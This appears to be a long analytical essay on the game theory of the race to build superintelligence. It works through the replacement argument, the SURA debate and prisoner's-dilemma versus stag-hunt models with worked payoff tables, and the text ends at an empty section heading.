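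The attacks could also grow into a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country that races may be overtaken, end up at war, or lose control of its AI. They see several ways a race could lead to war. Countries can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two of them could each go to war expecting to win. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country might also fear that its rival's AI could find its nuclear submarines or shoot down all its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such a system, but even a mistaken fear could make a government quick to fire.

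Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would start a preventive war. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and attacking a nuclear power to stop seemingly harmless research would be extraordinarily dangerous. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Burdette and Demelash suggest in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a state might also go to war to secure the advantage for itself.

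Even a small risk of war can cancel out the value of winning. Suppose a state values world dominance at 1, its present position at 0 and a great-power war at −5. If a successful project has a 30% chance of bringing dominance, the state should not proceed when the risk of war is above about 6%. If the chance of dominance is 90%, the limit rises to about 15%. But its rivals would then have three times as much reason to fear the project, so the risk of war would probably rise too. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a similar point in their case against racing.

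Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. A builder that would do this should count the added safety as part of the value of winning. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan depends on China not attacking first and on the American government caring enough about safety to slow down. They doubt the government would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people give it.

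Even a peaceful victory could go badly for the people who achieved it, because someone in particular would have to control the AI, and it might not be them. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators within the United States. A president might hope to become dictator, but so might a general, a security chief or an engineer with access to the system. Rulers ordinarily depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Someone who could replace them all with AI would no longer need their support or the president's.

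The head of a company is in a weaker position than a president, because as the company approached such power, its own government would have as much reason as a foreign one to intervene and could do so far more easily. A builder who seeks power should therefore multiply the value of winning by the chance of still being in charge afterwards. If losing everything to a usurper is as bad as ruling is good, seeking power is worthwhile only if that chance is above one half, even before counting the risks of war and loss of control.

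### When the gains are shared

Being first matters much less if the losers also benefit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* measures the winner's advantage on a scale from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The advantage is smaller if the benefits spread across borders and the winner isn't hostile. As it shrinks, pausing becomes the better choice for states even when the potential catastrophe is less severe.

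We can use the same scale to work out how much risk a builder should add to come first. Suppose a rival will build superintelligence with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the builder can overtake the rival only by hurrying, which raises the risk. If *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be, the most risk the builder should add is 0.9*W* / (1 + *C*).

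| Winner's advantage | Catastrophe as bad as winning is good | 10 times as bad | 50 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If winning has no advantage over losing, the builder should add no risk at all, however good superintelligence would be, because it would get the same benefits from its rival's superintelligence.

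The winner's advantage in a race can differ between a company and the person who runs it. Suppose the winner becomes 100 times richer and everyone else 10 times richer. A company that cares only about its market value gets less than a tenth of the winner's gain if it loses, so its *W* is about 0.9. For a chief executive who wants money to live on and has a risk aversion of 2, becoming 10 times richer provides 91% of the benefit of becoming 100 times richer, so *W* is 0.09. With a risk aversion of 1, *W* would be 0.5. A chief executive may therefore have little personal reason to hurry even if the company has a great deal to gain.

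Power is much harder to share than wealth. If one state dominates the world, the others are at its mercy, so two states that both want to dominate have a *W* close to 1. Two states that only want to be safe and prosperous could have a much lower *W*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation could deliver most of the benefits people expect from winning. They also note that losing is much less frightening if AI doesn't give the winner a decisive advantage, since the other countries could resist together and might later catch up.

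A leader could try to lower the winner's advantage by promising to share. Mateusz describes one such proposal, from a 2024 essay by Amodei, in which a coalition of democracies would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Such an offer could give other countries less reason to race or attack. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise without being punished, so a cautious rival would believe the offer only if it expected to remain strong enough to enforce it.

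## Stopping alone when others may continue

A builder that expects to do badly if a rival wins can defend building advanced AI by arguing that someone else will if it doesn't. That may well be true, but it justifies building only if the builder would be worse off if someone else built it than if it did so itself, and if refusing wouldn't change what the others do.

### The replacement argument in numbers

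Suppose a builder is certain to win if it builds. To this builder, winning is worth +1, losing to a rival −1 and a catastrophe −20, while a world in which nobody builds is worth 0. Its own project has a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rival's has a 12% risk. Let *q* be the probability that the rival builds if the builder abstains. Then

EV(build) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

EV(abstain) = *q* × (0.88 × (−1) + 0.12 × (−20)) = −3.28*q*

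Abstaining is better if *q* is below 1.1 / 3.28, or about 34%.

This builder would much prefer that nobody built advanced AI. Without a rival, its break-even risk would be 4.8%, less than half the risk its project carries, so it would go ahead only if a rival might build in its place.

If replacement is certain, building leaves the builder 2.18 better off than abstaining. Of that, only 0.38 comes from its project being safer than the rival's, and 1.8 comes from winning instead of losing. The builder should therefore go ahead even if its own risk were as high as 20%, compared with the rival's 12%. Companies that use the replacement argument in public tend to add that they are more careful than their competitors. A self-interested builder doesn't need to be more careful for the argument to work, but someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would. That person should build only if *q*,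 the probability of replacement, is above 83% (the ratio of the builder's 10% risk to the rival's 12%), and should never build if the rival is at least as safe.

The threshold moves a good deal when we change one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Abstaining is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| The rival's risk is 10% | 38% |
| The rival's risk is 20% | 23% |
| The builder's own risk is 5% | 2% |
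| The builder's own risk is 15% | 66% |
| Losing is worth 0 | 46% |
| Losing is as good as winning | 72% |
| Catastrophe is worth −10 | 5% |
| Catastrophe is worth −100 | 71% |

For a leading company, *q* is probably far above most of these figures. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in capability. If three rivals decided independently, each would need less than a 13% chance of building for *q* to stay below 34%.

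Most events that would stop a company's rivals, such as a new law or a market crash, would stop the company too, and then its own choice would make no difference. It should therefore estimate *q*, the chance that its rivals build, only for the futures in which it could have finished its own AI. A company that sees a 70% chance of a worldwide ban can't conclude that *q* is 30%, because its rivals may be almost certain to build if the ban doesn't come.

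### What taking part changes

Assuming that the builder always wins is optimistic. If there are four evenly matched builders, ours has a one in four chance of finishing first. Joining the race is then worth −2.74 (¼ × −1.1 + ¾ × −3.28), and abstaining is better if *q* is below 83%. Even if the others are certain to build, joining improves the builder's prospects by only 0.55.

This small gain can disappear if joining makes the race more dangerous. If a fourth competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds three percentage points to every builder's risk, joining is worth −3.32 and abstaining is worth −3.28. The builder should then stay out even though someone else will certainly build.

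杨 (2026), in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, reports that Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 after nearly two years there, believes the company accelerated the race by pushing the frontier forward. Zarkesh thinks competition with Anthropic may have led OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic may also have helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of its models. This view is plausible, but nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic. If the company stopped now, its researchers, customers and computing power might go to its rivals, and the race would then slow by less than the company's size suggests.

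A slower race could benefit the builder even if a rival eventually built advanced AI, because people would have more time to make it safe. The size of the benefit depends on how bad losing is. In the original example, even if a delay reduced the risk from the rival's AI from 12% to 1%, abstaining would be worth −1.19, still slightly less than building. If losing were worth 0 instead of −1, abstaining would be better once that risk fell below 5.5%. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost therefore gains little from a delay, but its chief executive, who could live comfortably in a world enriched by a rival's AI, might gain a lot.

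A builder that stops could also persuade others to stop. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a rival will build without that influence. A builder that is sure to win should then stop only if its example has at least a 65% chance of persuading everyone else. For one of four evenly matched builders, a 12% chance is enough.

No leading company has given up its place at the frontier to see how the others would respond, so the evidence on whether doing so would persuade anyone is indirect. A company that sacrificed billions in revenue would be harder to accuse of using its warnings as advertising. But its rivals might be glad to have one fewer competitor, and governments might conclude that the remaining companies had the risks under control.

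### The debate over "Against SURA"

These questions became a public controversy after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, notes that the resignation got more than 115 million views and that lawmakers suddenly began calling for regulation. Some people who fear AI now argue that companies should stop at once and their employees should quit, whatever anyone else does. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, named this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and criticised it in his essay *Against SURA*.

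*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, which covers companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning they take seriously the problem of getting AI to pursue the ends people intend. Under SURA, such a company must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its employees should quit even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. Such a country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects a country such as China to continue. Alexander complains that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race does continue.

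Alexander's own first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause. Because he thinks it probably won't happen, he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises its steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

1. The companies that take the danger seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
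3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

SURA would take the careful companies out of the race, leaving nobody to carry out Plan C. Alexander thinks a large share of the futures in which things go well depend on Plan C, and that SURA may not even make Plan A more likely.

Some invented numbers show what his argument depends on. Suppose a person has a 98% chance of surviving if there is a worldwide pause, and the chance of a pause is 10% if nobody follows SURA. If the careful companies stop and the pause doesn't happen, the race continues without them. The last column shows how likely the pause would have to become for SURA to leave this person no worse off.

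| Survival in a race with the careful companies | Survival in a race without them | Chance of a worldwide pause that SURA must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 78% | 19% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 12% |

Alexander's case is strong if a race is fairly survivable and the careful companies make it much safer. SURA would then have to quadruple the chance of a pause to break even. If the careful companies hardly differ from the others, or the race will probably kill everyone anyway, even a modest effect on public opinion could justify stopping.

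Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A will probably fail and that many good outcomes depend on Plan C, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that people have to choose between the plans as sharply as Alexander supposes. Educating politicians, for example, helps with both. He concedes that extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable ones to help it on balance. He also distinguishes what the world should do overall from what one more person or group should do. If hundreds of people are already preparing for Plan C inside the companies, the next person may well be more useful outside, campaigning for a halt.

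Neither Alexander nor Mowshowitz claims to know how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe during a race. Alexander lists the belief that doing so is nearly hopeless among the assumptions that could justify SURA, and Mowshowitz respects that belief but is not convinced. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander argues against the weakest kind of unilateral pause, since a company could instead stop and then resume if nobody followed.

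### Should a careful builder stay at the frontier?

Plan C assumes that a careful company can do more good at the front of the race than outside it. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker defends this idea in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, though Decker says his views are independent. He argues that caution takes money and time, so a company can monitor its training closely, or delay when something looks wrong, only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would have to take greater risks later.

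A careful company should therefore use its lead when a pause would do the most good. The benefit depends partly on the length of the lead. Suppose the company has a three-month lead, about what the best public models now have over open-weight ones, and spends it on safety work just before release. If such work halves the risk in a year, three months would reduce a 12% risk to about 10%. If it removes 90% of the risk in a year, three months would reduce 12% to about 7%. So Plan C is much more attractive if safety research goes very fast once the finished system exists, as Bostrom expects, than if it goes at close to its ordinary pace.

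Decker also thinks it is far too early to stop, because AI will have no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years. Without robots to run power stations and factories, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running, so a self-interested AI wouldn't do it. Decker also doubts that AI could improve itself in a sudden burst, because each new model has needed far more computing power than the last. He compares a pause now with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a language model that soon looked harmless.

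The point about robots is good, but it covers only an AI that wants to survive. Decker himself considers two dangers that don't require this. People could use AI to make biological weapons, or hacking could convince the great powers that they are at war. He thinks neither is likely. The short timelines forecast by Lifland and colleagues make his confidence about the next three years harder to accept. Large training runs slow an AI's self-improvement, but AI is already speeding up the research that makes those runs more productive.

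Decker's last argument is that nobody will ever know that they have made AI safe, so a pause "until it is safe" would never end. He compares this to the situation of a traveller who hears islanders say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The traveller can't prove that the word means "rabbit", but can still learn to talk with the islanders. Decker thinks people will similarly have to settle for AI that seems safe enough. But if that standard is good enough for releasing an AI, it is also good enough for ending a pause, so his argument counts only against people who would wait for proof.

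### Would the company really stop at the end?

Staying in the race in order to pause at the crucial moment only works if the company does pause. Anthropic's history is the best evidence about whether a company would pause. According to Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

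Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in their mission, and that this is the problem. If a company is convinced that it will do more good than its competitors, it has an altruistic reason to stay ahead of them, and any safety measure that might make it lose its lead begins to look harmful. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case people had to make for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

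The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. Amodei still says that the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build safely, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it had reached that point, and insiders could easily put off admitting it. According to 杨, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including bringing in outside evaluators and delaying the training of its next generation of models. This record suggests that Anthropic would give up some of its lead for safety, but it gives less reason to expect the company to let a rival overtake it.

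Plan C also requires the careful companies to trust one another enough to pause together. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's confidence in its own virtue makes this harder. When OpenAI voluntarily published data from its training runs, 杨 reports, people at Anthropic tended to see it as a competitive move rather than a sincere attempt to cooperate. If OpenAI were serious about safety, people at Anthropic would have had to reconsider whether their own race to the front was doing any good. This is one former employee's interpretation of colleagues' motives, but if it is right, a company's confidence in its own virtue leads it to carry out the first step of Plan C and makes it less likely to carry out the second.

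It's also unclear how much safer a careful company is. As Antonin recounts, Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work is sincere but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, thinks Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. Anthropic could still be much safer than its competitors, since they may have no plan either and less interest in finding one. But much better intentions may reduce risk only slightly, perhaps by no more than the two percentage points in the worked example.

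### If every builder thinks it is the careful one

Buterin finds Plan C disturbing because openly nationalistic technologists propose much the same thing. In both cases, people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before the bad side can. Alexander is more thoughtful and reluctant, but Buterin thinks the two plans call for the same actions.

Buterin's objection draws on Alexander's own earlier distinction between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate at its best, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. A lead in AI is clearly the second kind. Buterin prefers to act in ways that would make the world better if everybody acted the same way, and he points out that in many conflicts both sides have good reason to believe they are right.

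A self-interested builder can learn from this without sharing Buterin's ethics. If four companies each believe they are the careful one, all four will begin Plan C by racing, none will pull far ahead, and the dangerous moment will arrive sooner. At most one of them can be the most careful, so a company convinced that it is should ask whether it would be just as convinced if it were wrong.

Even so, one company may really be safer than the others, and outsiders can partly check this by comparing how long companies test their models, how well they secure them and what they have given up for safety. Buterin's objection is strongest against a company whose only evidence that it is safer is its own opinion.

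*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces part of Alexander's reply to Buterin on X. Alexander repeats that he would most like governments and everyone else to agree on a pause, and that his second choice is for the careful companies to arrange one among themselves. But he rejects the idea that the better side should surrender if both attempts fail. By analogy, he thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to give up or its soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't want a country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs. He dislikes both main American parties but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and he stays on X, which he hates, because bad people would dominate it if all the good ones left.

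Ben Pace offers different comparisons, in which the lesser evil can itself cause the disaster. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, having foiled the cartels' plot, should reward the militia or stop it too. In another, a country races to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, so that it can seize power before a worse country does the same.

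Pace identifies a weakness in Alexander's analogies. Voting for the Democrats doesn't carry a 10% chance of killing everyone, and Ukraine's army doesn't endanger Ukraine the way an AI could endanger its builder. Nuclear weapons are a closer match because an accident could start a war, but a country can keep them and hope never to use them, whereas a company that wins the AI race has to run the dangerous AI to benefit from it.

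But Pace's comparisons also leave out the hardest part of Alexander's problem, which is that nobody can stop the worse group. In the Mexican and nuclear examples, someone has already defeated that group, so *q* is close to zero and there is little reason to tolerate the other one. The Mexican example also takes the point of view of a government that can arrest both militias. A company has no such power over its rivals. A state does have it over the companies on its own territory, but a state that could stop them all would have little use for Plan C at home.

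### Is it wrong in itself?

The dispute so far has been about consequences, but some supporters of SURA also think it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, even if someone worse would otherwise build it. Philosophers call a moral view deontological if it judges some acts by the kind of act they are and not only by their results. Someone who holds such a view about murder wouldn't become a hired killer merely because the client would otherwise hire someone else. Mowshowitz isn't a deontologist, but he thinks that building such a machine is evil by deontological standards.

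If this claim is true, it doesn't matter what *q* is or whether quitting persuades anyone. But the claim needs to be more precise, because every power station and new drug has some chance of killing people, and hardly anyone thinks them all wrong. The rule would have to forbid serious risks to everyone's life, perhaps only when people haven't agreed to them, and its defenders would have to say how large a risk counts as serious. They also have to explain why a company should follow the rule if doing so makes everyone's death more likely. Alexander's comparison with Ukraine is useful here, because most people who think war is evil still allow a country to defend itself. A defender could answer that self-defence doesn't permit a country to gamble with the lives of everyone else on Earth.

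A self-interested builder can still have moral scruples, and we can calculate how strong they would have to be for it to refuse. In the original example, a builder that was sure of being replaced should still refuse if its discomfort at being responsible for such a project exceeded 2.18, more than twice the value of winning. For one of four evenly matched builders, the threshold is only 0.55, because it gains less by taking part. A builder with ordinary scruples might well refuse in the second case but not in the first.

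### Should employees quit?

Employees are easier to replace than companies. If one researcher among hundreds leaves, the company can hire another who is nearly as good, and the work will probably slow very little. So nearly all the effect of a single resignation must come from the attention it gets.

Antonin explains that Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety and resigned two months before receiving any shares. In the resignation posts, Coxon wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous as developing AI. A person who gives up money to deliver a warning is more believable than one who profits from the product, and Mowshowitz thinks that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. The resignation got plenty of attention, but it is less clear whether it has made a pause more likely. Calls for regulation don't always lead to laws, and the tenth resignation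 will probably get much less attention than the first.

The effect of a resignation also depends on the employee's job. Losing someone who makes models more capable may slow the company a little, while losing a safety researcher may make it more dangerous without slowing it. The advice in SURA, as Alexander defines it, is the same for both employees, which makes sense if the purpose is to refuse to take part or to alarm the public, but not if it is to make the company's next model safer. Resignations could also leave the least worried employees running the company, much as Alexander fears that if careful companies quit the race, it will be left to less careful ones.

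Decker warns that campaigners will lose their influence if they treat working for an AI company as proof of bad character, because the companies will then dismiss every warning as a ploy. This seems right about people who would oppose AI no matter how safe it was, but it is less convincing about Coxon and Zarkesh, who both chose to work on AI and describe Anthropic's concern for safety as sincere.

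A purely self-interested employee would almost never gain by quitting to reduce the danger. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life, forty more years are worth $10 million. To break even, someone who would forfeit $1 million in shares by leaving would have to believe that their departure reduced the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which no single resignation could plausibly do. If 500 employees could achieve that reduction by leaving together, each would only break even, and any one of them would do better to stay while the other 499 resigned.

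## When both builders would rather stop

The replacement argument assumes a fixed probability that the rival will build advanced AI. But the rival may also fear a catastrophe, and its decision may depend on what it guesses its competitor will do. If both builders would rather nobody built advanced AI, whether they can both stop depends on which of two games they are playing.

Most people assume the builders are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition saying that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, two rational builders will both build even if they would rather both stop. In a similar game, the stag hunt, they can both stop if each trusts the other to.

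### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) begins with two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a firearms charge. Whatever the other does, each robber is better off confessing, so both confess, though both would have done better by staying silent.

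The stag hunt comes from a remark of Rousseau's about hunters who abandon a deer when a hare runs past. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigns payoffs to the choices. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Neither hunter wants to desert a partner who is sure to stay, but a hunter who thinks the other is as likely to leave as to stay should go for the hare.

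Each game has four payoffs with traditional names. The table lists them for two examples about nuclear weapons from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that a philosophy teacher published in August 2026. In the first, weapons cost 1 to build, and a country that has them can take 2 from a country that doesn't. In the second, both countries already have weapons, and each could retaliate after an attack, though less effectively than if it had fired first.

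| What a country gets if | Name | Building the weapons | Firing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Reward | 0 | 0 |
| It goes ahead and the other holds back | Temptation | +1 | −2 |
| Both go ahead | Punishment | −1 | −4 |
| It holds back and the other goes ahead | Sucker's payoff | −2 | −5 |

Building the weapons is a prisoner's dilemma, and firing them is a stag hunt. The orderings are:

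- Prisoner's dilemma: temptation > reward > punishment > sucker's payoff.
- Stag hunt: the reward is higher than the temptation and the punishment, and both of these are higher than the sucker's payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to go ahead. The stag hunt has a second equilibrium, in which both hold back, and both players prefer it.

In both games, a player who expects the other to go ahead should go ahead too. So we can't infer which game the companies are in from the petitioners' point that any company would lose out by slowing down alone. That depends on what a company would do if it knew for certain that all the others had stopped. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would carry on and take the prize, and in a stag hunt if it would be relieved and stop too.

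### Where one game turns into the other

The August post works out when the AI race is one game and when it is the other. Two builders each choose whether to build superintelligence. Winning is worth *W*, which here means the value of winning and not the winner's advantage. Losing is worth −*W*, because the winner takes from the loser whatever it gains. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner then loses control of its AI with probability *p*, and both builders get *D*, the value of doom, which is a negative number. If neither builds, nothing changes, and both get 0. The four payoffs are:

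- Reward: 0
- Temptation: (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*
- Punishment: *pD*
- Sucker's payoff: −(1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*

In the punishment payoff, the even chances of winning and losing cancel out, so only the danger remains. The punishment is always worse than the reward and better than the sucker's payoff. The type of game therefore depends on whether the temptation is above or below 0. Holding back together is an equilibrium if

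(1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* < 0

If we write |*D*| for the size of the loss, this becomes *p*|*D*| > (1 − *p*)*W*, and solving for *p* gives

*p* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

The right-hand side is again the break-even risk when abstaining is worth 0. A builder whose rival has stopped is in the same position as one that never had a rival, so it should go ahead only if the risk is below its break-even risk.

The next table gives two cases with a 10% risk, where winning is worth +1 and losing −1.

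| What a builder gets if | Doom is worth −5 | Doom is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Both build | −0.5 | −2 |
| It holds back alone | −1.4 | −2.9 |
| Risk at which the game changes | 16.7% | 4.8% |

If doom has a payoff of −5, the builders face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that neither built, but if one stops, the other gains 0.4 by building. An agreement to stop would collapse unless somebody could punish a builder that broke it.

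With doom at −20, the payoffs form a stag hunt. A builder that broke the agreement would be sure to win but would still be 1.1 worse off than if it had kept it, so neither has a reason to cheat. They may still race, because a builder that expects the other to race gets −2 by racing and −2.9 by holding back. Each would then be building only because it fears the other will. With these numbers, a builder should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 45% likely to do so.

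The value of losing doesn't appear in the formula for the temptation, because a builder whose rival has stopped can't lose to it. Yet people who think an agreement is hopeless usually stress how terrible it would be to lose. The post quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that countries can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and firing it are the same act. If the other side builds one in secret and keeps it under control, Ash argues, it has won, and nobody can retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". But the crossover is at 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the crossover is at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%.

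Ash is still right that the worse it is to lose, the surer a builder must be that its rival has really stopped, and that a secret project would be hard to counter. Aschenbrenner, whom the post also quotes, similarly says that "breakout" from a treaty would be too easy. These are good reasons to doubt that the two sides will ever trust each other, but they don't show that a builder that trusted its rival would want to cheat.

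### Changing the assumptions

The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is less bad, a third game can arise when the risk is very low. Suppose winning is worth +1, losing −0.5 and doom −20. If the risk is below about 1.2%, both builders would rather race than hold back together. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and no treaty can improve on it because neither side wants one.

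Two chief executives who mainly want a longer life could be in much the same position even if the risk were far higher. Using Bostrom's figures and a 10% risk, each can expect to live 1,260 years if either builds and the winner shares the cure, compared with 40 years if neither builds. Neither would want to stop, except to make the launch safer.

The model also assumes that the first superintelligence defeats or prevents all the others, so a second project adds no danger of its own. The philosophy teacher notes in the comments under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that without this assumption, holding back can be the best choice even when the rival builds.

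For example, in the case with doom at −20, suppose each AI has an independent 10% chance of escaping control, and the loser's AI would be as deadly as the winner's. Two projects then carry a combined risk of 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If its rival races, a builder can expect −3.8 from racing too and −2.9 from holding back, so it should stop even if it is certain that its rival won't. If an escaped AI on the losing side would cause doom less than half the time, the game is again a stag hunt. With doom at −5, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma however likely the loser's escaped AI is to cause doom.

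This undermines the replacement argument, which works only if a builder's AI replaces its rival's instead of adding to it. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world can reply that the winner would shut down the loser's project. But if the winner can't do that, builders have less to fear from losing, which is another reason not to race.

### When one state is ahead

Two real builders are seldom exactly level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, most of them philosophers, models two states of which one may be ahead. Four variables describe their situation:

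- The capability gap is the size of the leader's lead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1, as before. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 minus the winner's advantage.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, measured against the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty determines how far luck can overturn a lead.

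Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses takes every precaution and runs no risk. A state that races moves faster but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, including the one by Grace and colleagues. It can't be read directly from the surveys, because the share of researchers who are worried isn't a probability of catastrophe.

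For each state, the model has two thresholds for how bad a catastrophe would be. Above the cooperation threshold, the state prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the unilateral threshold, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. When the states are level, both have the same thresholds, which follow from the formulas in the appendix.

| Two equally capable states | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
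|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in Trust, which is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty or a smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds.

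The fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. With a capability gap of 0.2, low uncertainty and a winner who takes everything, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states race or both pause. If only the laggard races, its chance rises from 12% to 38%. This happens when a catastrophe is between about 1.35 and 3.56 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses, accepting a 62% chance of winning because its win would carry no risk, while the laggard races because it would rather risk a catastrophe than settle for a 12% chance of winning safely. Below that range both race, and above it both pause.

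Subversion isn't a disaster for the leader, because the total risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. But the leader can't improve matters by earning the laggard's trust, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused. The leader would have to change what the laggard stands to gain, perhaps by promising it a share of the benefits.

Restraint is easier to sustain in the model than in the August post. Suppose doom is worth −5 on the post's scale, where winning is worth +1 and losing −1. This equals a cost of 2 on the scale of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where a safe win is worth 1 and a total loss 0. At a 15% risk, the post's formula gives a prisoner's dilemma, but the table above puts two evenly matched states with a cost of 2 in the world of Trust. The results differ because, in the post, a builder is certain to win if its rival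 has stopped. In the model, a state that races against a paused rival wins only 82% of the time, so it has less to gain by cheating.

That difference comes from what "pausing" means. In the post, neither builder gets superintelligence if both hold back. In the other model, two states that pause are only building later and more carefully, so one of them still wins superintelligence, and nothing goes wrong. A long enough pause might remove nearly all the risk, but nobody can promise that it would remove all of it. The model's uncertainty variable supposedly reflects doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, yet in the formulas one of the two states always builds it. The exact thresholds therefore deserve little confidence, though it makes sense that the trailing state would be harder to stop.

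*The Selfish Moratorium*, a popular essay by the same group, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, points out that the prisoner's dilemma argument tacitly assumes the harm from losing control would be smaller than the benefit of supremacy. This assumption causes no problems in an ordinary arms race, because a missile mainly hurts the enemy. But an uncontrolled superintelligence would also threaten the country that built it, so coming first would give no protection.

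The essay argues that states increasingly see this danger, citing opinion polls, an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and the creation of government institutes for AI safety. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and a president may not share the public's worry. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the danger.

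### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

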